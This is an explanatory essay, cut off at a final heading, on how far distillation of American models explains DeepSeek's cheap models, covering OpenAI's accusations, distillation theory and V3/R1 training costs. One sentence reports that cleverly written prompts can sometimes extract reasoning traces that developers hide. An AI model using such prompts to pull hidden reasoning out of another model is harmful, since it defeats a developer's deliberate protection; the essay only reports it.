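# How much distillation can explain DeepSeek's low-cost capabilities

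## OpenAI's claim and the question it raises

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives Google's Gemini Flash series as an example.

Distillation became a political issue because of DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, that released models close to the best American ones in the winter of 2024–25 and reported spending very little to train them. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was distilling American models without permission. Many people in Washington already believed distillation explained DeepSeek's success. It may well be part of the explanation,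 but it is much harder to establish how much distillation contributed than whether DeepSeek used it.

### The memo of February 2026

OpenAI addressed its memo, "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", to the House Select Committee on China, which studies American rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party. The timing was related to a stronger model that OpenAI expected DeepSeek to release around the Lunar New Year. OpenAI offered the committee an updated assessment of DeepSeek's "evolving distillation tactics", as quoted in TelecomLive's *Sam Altman’s OpenAI accuses Chinese DeepSeek of copying AI models*.

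OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by ..." and other leading American labs. Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026), in the Reuters article *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*, quoted two more specific claims behind this charge. OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees "developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions", including the use of third-party routers, which pass a customer's requests on to a model and can hide where they come from. It also said DeepSeek employees had developed code to query American models and "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

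Bloomberg's account, carried by the Taipei Times (2026), also mentions networks of unauthorised resellers of OpenAI's services. Mahmood (2026), an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, quoted OpenAI more fully to the same committee in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. According to OpenAI, the people behind these campaigns were no longer just collecting training data but also using OpenAI's models to filter data and simulate human feedback. OpenAI extended the accusation to other large Chinese developers and some university labs. It forbids using its outputs to "create imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities", as quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), but it did not object to distillation as such. "Frontier" here means the most capable models of the day.

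Disguised access and automated querying can both have innocent explanations. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so an engineer there would need a workaround for any use. Every business customer of an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) writes code to query it, and AI companies routinely run scripts against rivals' models to compare scores. The accusation therefore depends on the words "for distillation", and in the quoted passages OpenAI does not disclose how it knew the purpose. Collecting outputs also does not prove that DeepSeek trained a released model on them.

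Neither the Reuters nor the Bloomberg account includes figures for how many requests DeepSeek's staff sent, how much text they collected, or how much any DeepSeek model improved as a result. Mahmood quotes the memo at some length and favours a hard line, but he takes his volume figures from a disclosure that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published later that month.

According to Bloomberg, the warning in OpenAI's memo was about the training of the successor to R1, the model DeepSeek released in January 2025. Evidence about what DeepSeek employees did in 2025 and early 2026 is relevant to that successor, but it is of little help in explaining how DeepSeek made the models that first caused the alarm.

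### V3, R1 and the first accusation

Those models were V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released on 20 January 2025. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, put V3 on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1 on a par with its o1, both at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January, shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 18%, erasing $589 billion in market value. Investors had assumed that models this good required enormous spending on such chips, and the United States had restricted the sale of the best ones to China. Press reports put the training cost at roughly $6 million, a figure that comes from DeepSeek's own account of V3 and leaves out much of the company's spending.

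OpenAI raised the charge of distillation within days. Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, which would breach OpenAI's terms of service. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done so but did not describe it, as Fortune (2025) noted. Some of the evidence apparently predated both releases. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers observed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data out through OpenAI's API. In April 2025 the House committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. OpenAI did not go to court, and The Business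 Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says 'no plans' to sue China's DeepSeek* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, telling reporters in Tokyo that the company had "no plans to sue DeepSeek right now".

The accusations have continued with each generation of models. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) reported an accusation by three US security agencies in September 2026. A report the following month linked DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026).

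### How a language model is trained

What a teacher's outputs can contribute depends on where they enter the training process.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities are its parameters, or weights. Toner, who runs a Georgetown University centre on security and technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, estimates that the weights of today's leading models probably fill a file of several terabytes. DeepSeek publishes the weights of V3 and R1, a practice known as open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models private and sells access, so customers receive text but not the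 weights. Distillation uses only that text, which makes it different from stealing a model. Toner told senators that distillation can only be one part of a larger training process.

That process begins with pretraining, the most expensive stage. The model is trained on trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the public internet. At each position, the training program checks the probability, *p*, that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. The program is minimising the average of −log *p* over the whole text. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised by Inside Privacy. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but tends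 to continue a user's question instead of answering it.

Post-training is everything done to the base model afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token rule to a far smaller set of example prompts and good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) can work without example answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt (for example, by comparing the result with a known solution or running the code), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which write out long step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. R1 shows its trace to the user. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that many American developers hide their models' traces so that competitors cannot train on them, but that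 cleverly written prompts can sometimes extract them.

According to CNAS, a teacher model can write new training text, supply reasoning traces, remove errors and duplicates from a dataset, or grade the student's attempts during RL. Reuters described distillation as an older model evaluating a newer one's answers, which describes only the last of these uses. The more familiar form is SFT on answers the teacher wrote.

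The benefit is also hard to estimate because the training stages affect one another. CNAS points out that a model trained with SFT on good worked solutions can solve more problems during RL, and so has more successful attempts to learn from. A modest amount of teacher text could therefore have a disproportionately large effect. But it could also be nearly redundant, if RL with a little more compute would have produced an equally capable model.

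### Three questions

Arguments about DeepSeek tend not to separate the questions of whether it distilled American models, how much it gained and whether the gain was unfair. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, treated all three as settled when he responded to the memo. He said Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

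Whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models depends on what text it trained on and where that text came from. Account records, network traffic and the behaviour of the released models can all provide evidence. Distillation is also a matter of degree, because ChatGPT's writing is common on the public web, and a company that scrapes the web will train on some of it without sending OpenAI a request.

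Even if the answer to that question is yes, the size of the gain is uncertain, as people who otherwise disagree in this dispute acknowledge. Toner found it "not clear" from public information how significant distillation is for Chinese AI, and thought it unlikely to be the main factor. Just Security's article argues for sanctions, but its author acknowledges that the improvement from any given campaign is difficult to measure from outside. Mahmood told the committee that Chinese AI development is "largely founded on" distillation, but also that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds it up.

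Mahmood makes the stronger statement because Chinese models have trailed American ones by a steady interval, about seven months on average, which independent innovation would be unlikely to produce. But one would expect a steady lag from any competent follower. Chinese engineers read published research and can study rival products, and researchers who change employers carry know-how with them. The lag does not show which of these channels produced it, or that distillation was the main one. CNAS infers that distillation is useful because well-run firms in a cutthroat market would not go to such trouble if it were not worthwhile. That is reasonable, but it shows only that the firms expected the benefit to exceed the cost. If collecting outputs is cheap compared with the rest of training, a small benefit would be enough.

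Whether distillation is fair is a separate question that depends on contract terms, what other AI companies do, and how OpenAI got its own training data. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole* is about the last of these. The fairness of a company's methods doesn't determine how much it gains from them.

### What it would mean for distillation to explain the results

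The claim that distillation explains DeepSeek's results depends on a comparison between the real company and a hypothetical one with the same engineers, chips and time, but no outputs from American models. There are two ways to make this comparison.

- **Capability:** for the same money, how much worse would the models have been?
- **Cost:** for models just as good, how much more would DeepSeek have had to spend?

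The answers can differ, as a hypothetical example shows. If a distilled model scores 80 on a mathematics test, and an otherwise identical model trained for the same money without the teacher scores 74, distillation has added six points. If another $1 million of RL would raise the second model to 80, distillation has saved $1 million, which is 20% of the budget for a $5 million project but only 0.2% for a $500 million one. If no affordable amount of further training would close the gap, the same six points represent a much larger saving.

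The $6 million figure is for training a model, while the price DeepSeek charges users depends mainly on what it costs to run the finished model. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, treats the accusation of distillation as contradicting DeepSeek's low reported costs, since DeepSeek may have relied on Western models in place of its own hardware. That can be only partly right, because a teacher model's outputs are data. They can spare a company the people and computing it would otherwise need to produce similar data, and perhaps some failed experiments, but the company still has to train the student model on its own chips.

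Without American outputs, DeepSeek could have paid specialists to write examples, generated data with its own earlier models or used the outputs of other companies' open-weight models. The contribution of American outputs is how much they improved on the best available substitute, so it could be small even if DeepSeek used them heavily. According to CNAS, China's industry for supplying expert-written data and RL tasks is underdeveloped compared with the American one, which is a reason to think the contribution was considerable. This makes expert-written examples expensive, but the other substitutes would still have been available.

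The direct test, as CNAS describes it, would be to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders can't run this test because they have neither the baseline model nor DeepSeek's proprietary training data, and the records of what DeepSeek drew from American models are scattered among the companies that host those models. Even with all of that, the training runs for a current model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because science and programming skills are easier to distil, but CNAS notes that it could equally be because Chinese companies put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

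## Theory: what a model's outputs can teach another model

A company that queries a rival's model through an API normally gets text back. In the original form of distillation, logit distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probability for every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone. Much of the theory concerns logit distillation, so it matters how much a company loses by having only text.

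### Full probabilities and sampled text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual formula. Their models classified images and speech sounds, but a language model does much the same job when it chooses among tokens. The network computes a score *z*, called a logit, for each token *v* and converts the scores into probabilities:

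p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)/T)

The temperature *T* is normally 1. A higher value evens out the probabilities, which makes differences among the unlikely tokens easier to learn from. The student computes its own probabilities *q* at the same temperature, and training minimises

L = −T² Σᵥ p(v) log q(v)

This quantity, the cross-entropy, is smallest when *q* equals *p* for every token. The factor T² offsets the weaker training signal at high temperatures, so the loss keeps its relative weight when a lab combines it with ordinary training.

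The probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers also carry information. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW, which a model is unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck and far less likely to mistake for a carrot. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities.

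With text alone, the lab collects answers that the teacher has written and trains the student to predict them token by token. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) set out this approach for machine translation. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer *y* of *n* tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the ordinary SFT loss, with the teacher in place of a human writer.

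Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives each one third. A training step moves each token's score in proportion to the gap between its target and the student's current probability. If the targets are the teacher's full probabilities, the gaps are +0.37, −0.13 and −0.23, so a single step already reflects the teacher's preference for the second token over the third.

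If the lab has only one sampled token, it will be the teacher's most likely token seven times in ten. The target for that token is then 1 and for the others 0, so the scores move by +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, and the student learns nothing about how the two less likely tokens compare. One time in ten, the sample is the teacher's least likely token, and the step raises the student's score for that token instead.

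Over many samples these errors cancel, and the average step is again +0.37, −0.13 and −0.23. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by an American AI company, accordingly describes sampling as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But accuracy improves slowly. After 100 samples the estimate of the 0.1 probability is typically off by 0.03, and after 10,000 by 0.003. A lab also rarely samples the same position twice, because answers soon diverge, so the errors have to average out across similar positions in many different answers. The main loss from training on text alone is therefore efficiency, but the student also misses very unlikely tokens, with probabilities of perhaps one in a million, because they almost never appear in samples.

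The full probabilities are hard to store, even for a lab that has them. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, used a 9-billion-parameter teacher to help pretrain a 1.9-billion-parameter student. Storing all the probabilities for 100 billion tokens would have taken 58.6 petabytes, so they kept only the most likely tokens at each position, which took about 15 terabytes. The student's average score was 1.6% higher than that of a model pretrained without the teacher. Keeping only the teacher's top choice also helped a little, perhaps because it filtered noise out of the text.

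A company distilling a closed model doesn't have this option because the API doesn't expose the necessary information, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The newsletter article suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now call distillation.

### What a lab can use a teacher for

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes between teachers that supply answers, teachers that judge responses and teachers that provide a probability distribution over tokens. A closed API allows the first two kinds, and a lab can use their answers and judgments in several ways.

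| What the teacher does | Where it enters training | What it could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Writes final answers | SFT | Example answers by paid writers |
| Writes reasoning traces | SFT, usually before RL | Worked solutions by specialists, and some early RL |
| Grades the student's attempts | RL | Human raters, or a grading model of the lab's own |
| Writes new tasks | SFT and RL | People who write problems and tests |
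| Cleans or rewrites data | Pretraining and post-training | Human reviewers and the lab's own filtering models |
| Leaves text on the public web | Pretraining | A little of the SFT, by accident |

Final answers are easy to collect and show the student what a good reply looks like, but the student can learn more from each problem with reasoning traces. In RL, a mark of right or wrong gives the student at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt, whereas a trace provides a target at every token. Traces can also give the student a head start in RL, as CNAS noted.

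A teacher's grading matters most where no program can check the result, as with essays or advice. The lab sends the teacher a student's attempt with a list of criteria, and uses the teacher's mark as the reward. But the student has to generate the attempts, and Interconnects points out that this takes most of the computation in RL. A teacher can therefore replace the graders, but the lab still has to do most of the computation.

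If a teacher model only writes tasks or cleans data, the student may never imitate its answers. Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly benign work of this kind, in which a lab has a model generate many tokens to get a few good tokens of training data. This can still save a lot of labour, and it would probably leave little trace in the finished model's behaviour.

None of these uses replaces pretraining. According to Interconnects, the SFT dataset for Olmo 3, an openly documented American model, contained 20 billion tokens. That is large for SFT but tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

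How much a lab distils by accident depends partly on how much of the web is AI-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied AI detectors to 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Its growth rates imply a share of about 11% in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released V3, and the share would have been lower when DeepSeek was collecting the data. These figures count pages, not words, and cover every company's models, and labs filter web text before using it. Accidental distillation was therefore probably minor for V3. It could familiarise a base model with the way chatbots answer, but could hardly supply the long worked solutions a reasoning model needs. It will matter more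 for models trained on recent web pages.

### Coverage, capacity and hidden reasoning

A student model learns mainly about the kinds of input in its examples, but the teacher's probabilities can also teach it about others. Hinton and colleagues tested this by removing every 3 from the digits they used to train a student. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test once they had corrected its general bias against that answer, because the teacher's probabilities for each remaining digit indicated how much it resembled a 3. A student that saw only the teacher's final labels would have had no information about 3s. Text-only distillation therefore depends more on the choice of prompts. A lab needs prompts in every area it wants to improve, and each one it sends to a rival's API costs money and adds to the risk of detection.

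The student must also be able to learn what the teacher does. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared teachers and students of many sizes, up to 12.6 billion parameters, and found that improving the teacher helps the student up to a point, after which the student gets worse. This effect is known as the capacity gap. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) found something similar with a student of 1.7 billion parameters. A teacher of the same size, pretrained on six times as much text as the student, raised the student's average accuracy by 4.3%, while a teacher of 8 billion parameters, pretrained on the same amount of text as the smaller teacher, raised it by only 2.8%. Some teachers weaker than the student also helped.

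Both studies used logit distillation in pretraining, with models far smaller than DeepSeek's flagships, so their percentages don't apply to DeepSeek. The studies do suggest that the best American model is not necessarily the best teacher. Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation could not beat ordinary training when both had enough data or computing power. It was more efficient only when the student's training budget was limited and the teacher either already existed or had other uses. A company that queries a rival's model meets the second condition, because the rival has already paid to train the teacher. If the result holds for post-training too, distillation would mainly be a way to save money and time.

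Developers can further limit what a student learns from their models by hiding the reasoning traces. If an API returns only the final answer, SFT trains the student to jump straight from question to answer, which helps little with problems that require intermediate steps. The teacher's answers are still useful in RL, where a program can check the student's own attempts against them. But the student then has to find the intermediate steps on its own, and its developer has to pay for that training.

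### Errors that compound

A student model can learn its training examples well and still make mistakes in a long answer. In training, it predicts each token from text the teacher wrote, but when it generates an answer, it predicts each token from its own earlier text, including any mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied this problem for machines that learn by imitation, such as robots. Suppose a task has *n* steps, and the student takes a wrong step with probability ε in situations the teacher would reach. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the student would make about nε of them. But a wrong step can lead to a situation the student's examples never covered, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. A first mistake at step *t* can spoil all the remaining n − t steps, and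 adding up these losses over every possible *t* gives about n²ε/2. The paper's theorem, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, limits the extra loss to no more than n²ε, and in some problems the loss does grow with the square of the task's length.

If a model took one wrong step per 100,000 tokens and its mistakes were independent, a 1,000-token answer would contain 0.01 mistakes on average, while the quadratic bound is 10. For a 10,000-token reasoning trace, the average would be 0.1 and the bound 1,000.

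This is a worst case, and later work has narrowed it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) considers a student that could in principle reproduce its teacher exactly, uses the same parameters at every step, and is trained with the logarithmic loss, as language models are. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of examples the student needs grows only in proportion to length. It need not grow with length at all if the whole task gets a single score, like a mathematics problem with one right answer. If the teacher acts partly at random, as language models usually do, the number can still grow quadratically when every step adds to the score.

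Most real students cannot reproduce their teachers exactly. Rohatgi and Block (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, in this case, any next-token-style objective can leave a student worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to output length. The risk to long reasoning is greatest when a small student learns from a much more capable teacher, though the theory does not imply that the reasoning must fail. Traces in which the teacher corrects its own errors may reduce this risk, because they include examples of recovery.

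### On-policy distillation

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The student acts, the teacher shows what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and the student trains on these corrections as well as the original examples. The student's extra loss then grows roughly as *unε*, where *u* is the most that a single wrong step can add to the loss if the teacher takes over afterwards. When the teacher can recover quickly from the student's mistakes, *u* is small and the extra loss grows linearly with *n*.

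On-policy distillation brings this idea to language models. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher rated it higher than the student did, and less likely if the teacher rated it lower. At each position this reduces

D = Σᵥ q(v) [log q(v) − log p(v)]

which is known as the reverse KL divergence. Ordinary logit distillation minimises the forward version, in which *p* and *q* change places.

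Thinking Machines compares RL to playing chess and finding out only who won. It compares SFT on a teacher's answers to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach, and on-policy distillation to having an expert grade every move the novice makes. Its post quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, which started with a student model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. RL raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

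The method requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student chose, which closed APIs do not normally supply. A lab can use it with its own models or with open-weight ones, and Song and Zheng's survey lists DeepSeek's V4 as an example. With a closed American model, the lab would have to use substitutes, some of which, according to the survey, need only text. For instance, the teacher can continue an answer that the student has begun, or the lab can use the teacher's answers to derive criteria for scoring the student's attempts.

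On-policy distillation also seems to pass on skills better than facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested this with tasks in which the facts were random entries in lookup tables and the skill was combining known entries in a branching order. Students whose teacher had the extra skill solved 79.10% of problems whose structure had appeared in neither the teacher's training nor their own, but students whose teacher had extra facts correctly answered only 13.12% of questions about them. Using forward KL, which training on text sampled from the teacher approximates, restored much of the factual learning. The models were small and the tasks artificial, but the result suggests that a lab can transfer a general skill with a limited set of prompts, while arbitrary facts have to appear in the teacher's text.

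### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student model can apparently surpass its teacher. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, an example Interconnects uses, was probably distilled from the larger Claude Opus and was at one time the better model. If a student could never surpass its teacher, any test on which DeepSeek beat its supposed American teacher would count as evidence against distillation, and companies that distil would always stay behind.

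The claim is true of a perfect imitator. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a student that exactly reproduces an equal mixture of its sources. The student's expected score is the average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the best of them. But a student can pick its most likely token every time instead of sampling from the probabilities it has learned. If the 0.7 token in the earlier example is correct, a teacher that samples is right 70% of the time, while a student with the same probabilities that always picks the most likely token is right every time.

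Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games between people rated no higher than 1000. When the models almost always played the move they had given the highest probability, they reached a level of about 1500. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from, which the researchers attributed to less diversity in the data. When a model learns from a single AI teacher, part of any such gain over the teacher is illusory, because the teacher could also pick its most likely token.

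A student can surpass its teacher if the lab checks the teacher's answers before training on them. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem one time in five. A lab that collects eight independent solutions to each problem has an 83% chance of getting at least one correct solution, and if a program can check them, the lab can discard the incorrect ones. A student trained only on the correct solutions may solve such problems more reliably than the teacher does. The extra information comes from the checker, so this method works for mathematics and code but much less well for essays, which are hard for a program to check.

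Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, found that checking success also helps in on-policy distillation. On simulated household tasks, a small student's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, above its teacher's 68.9%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued. Imitation quickly corrected the student's weak decisions, but then gradually undid good decisions that the teacher would not have made. When the researchers stopped the student from imitating the teacher on choices that had led to success, it kept its gains and improved further. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), which uses a different variant of the method, reports that a student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.11% on six tests, compared with 73.82% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher.

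Training on several teachers can cancel out some of their individual mistakes. Hinton and colleagues trained one student on the averaged predictions of ten speech-recognition models. The student classified 60.8% of sound segments correctly, compared with 58.9% for a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain with 100 simulated experts writing about fictional facts. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, but a model trained on all their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent, so the right answer was usually the most common one. Commercial AI models learn from much the same web pages and probably share many errors, which would make pooling them less effective. A lab could still use programming examples from one company's model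 and mathematics from another's to train a student that is better overall than either.

RL after distillation removes the ceiling set by the teacher wherever a program can check the results, because the reward no longer depends on what the teacher would have done. In the Qwen figures, RL added 12.6 points after the student had finished training on its teacher's examples. This shows that the student could keep improving without a teacher, though it doesn't establish that the student surpassed its own. How far it can improve depends on the base model, the supply of checkable problems and the computing power its owner can afford.

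## What DeepSeek spent and what made it cheap

The $5.6 million that made DeepSeek famous is an estimate of what renting the chips for V3's final training run would have cost. DeepSeek added up the hours each chip ran and multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a type of GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI training). Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips than its H100, to comply with American export rules. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China as well in 2023.

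| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 95.6% |
| Adapting the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | 4.3% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | |

The whole run would have kept the 2,048 chips busy for about 57 days. Post-training, the stage that usually uses a teacher model's outputs, accounts for $10,000 of the bill. Distillation therefore could have done very little to reduce this bill, though it could have saved work not included in it or produced a better model for the same money.

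heise online's *DeepSeek* points out that the rent is hypothetical. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million. DeepSeek also stated that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one component of a model to see how much it contributes. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes this caveat and criticizes the public reaction to the figure, because DeepSeek had never presented it as the full cost.

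DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so R1's cost is in addition to V3's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts it at $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. The largest item was $202,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by RL alone on 512 chips for about 198 hours. Creating the SFT data cost $10,000, and training R1 itself cost $82,000. The total omits preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds roughly $6 million for the base model, which some headlines left out when they treated $294,000 as the price of the whole model. On DeepSeek's figures, the final training of V3 and R1 together cost $5.87 million.

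### Checking the hours against the computation

Outsiders can test whether so few GPU hours would have been enough. When a model processes a token, each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation again. Training therefore needs roughly six operations per parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

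C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports a slightly higher figure of 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ in total. This count includes the work of comparing tokens with one another, which the simple rule leaves out. By either count, training V3 took less than 4% of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025.

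Dividing these totals by the reported pretraining hours gives 340 to 390 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35% to 39% of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Meta also published its GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, gives the figure as 30.84 million hours for 15 trillion tokens, or about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have run at an ordinary speed, so hidden chips aren't needed to explain the reported run. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but the number of tokens and the hours are DeepSeek's own unverified figures.

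### Hardware, research and staff

Running an AI company costs far more than one training run. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. According to TechSpot, more than $500 million of the investment was for GPUs. Tom's Hardware, reporting the same estimate, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800 and H100.

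These are outside estimates of a private company's equipment, which DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, and High-Flyer also uses it for trading. DeepSeek uses the chips for years, both to run finished models for customers and to train many models besides V3. Zhao and colleagues mention "just over two thousand GPUs" in the network that trained V3, but this doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis, since a company can own several clusters.

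The V3 cluster alone would cost $36 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour, more than six times the cost of the final run. If DeepSeek employed 150 researchers and engineers at an average salary of $200,000, they would add $30 million a year. Distillation could have saved the most money on these development costs, if it spared DeepSeek from experimenting with data or writing training examples. It would not have replaced experiments on chips and model architecture.

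The costs of American models should be counted the same way. Scientific American says that rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and TechSpot gives a similar figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On that basis, rival models cost perhaps several times as much as DeepSeek's. The gap looked much larger in January 2025 because many people compared the cost of DeepSeek's final run with American companies' entire spending on data centres.

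### The cost of distilled data

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* called the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it also leaves out the full cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through "extensive malicious distillation". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development.

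The agencies are right that the total excludes any such cost. It covers only chip time, so it also excludes the cost of collecting web pages and paying people to write examples. But the advisory gives no figure for the omitted cost, and a rough calculation suggests the fees would have been small.

R1's SFT dataset shows how much text this kind of training needs, though DeepSeek says it generated the reasoning examples with its own models. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and $60 for o1. At those prices, 4.3 billion tokens would have cost $43,000 to $259,000, plus a little for the prompts. That is 0.7% to 4.4% of the combined bill for V3 and R1.

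The real fee could have been higher or lower. A lab that bought four answers to each problem and kept the best would have paid up to $1 million at o1's price. The fee would have been lower with cheaper access, such as the premium subscriptions that the agencies describe companies sharing among teams of developers. OpenAI charged for o1's reasoning tokens but hid them, so a customer paying $60 per million did not receive the full traces. The advisory cites "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for all six Chinese companies it names. Even 10 billion tokens would have cost $600,000 at o1's price, and V3's bill could include only data that DeepSeek collected before December 2024.

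The cost of developing the teacher is the much larger omission. OpenAI paid for the research, failed experiments, human-written data and training runs behind GPT-4o and o1. A distiller gets some of the benefit for the price of the tokens. DeepSeek had substitutes for the teacher, so it did not save that entire cost, but the token price is still a poor measure of what the data was worth.

Saving money may not have been the main reason to use an American teacher. DeepSeek reports spending $10,000 of chip time to create R1's SFT data, less than the cheapest purchase in the calculation above. But to generate that data it first needed a model that could reason, R1-Zero, which had cost $202,000. A company without such a model might buy traces to save time or avoid the risk that its own RL would fail, even if the purchase saved little money.

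### Using a small part of the model for each token

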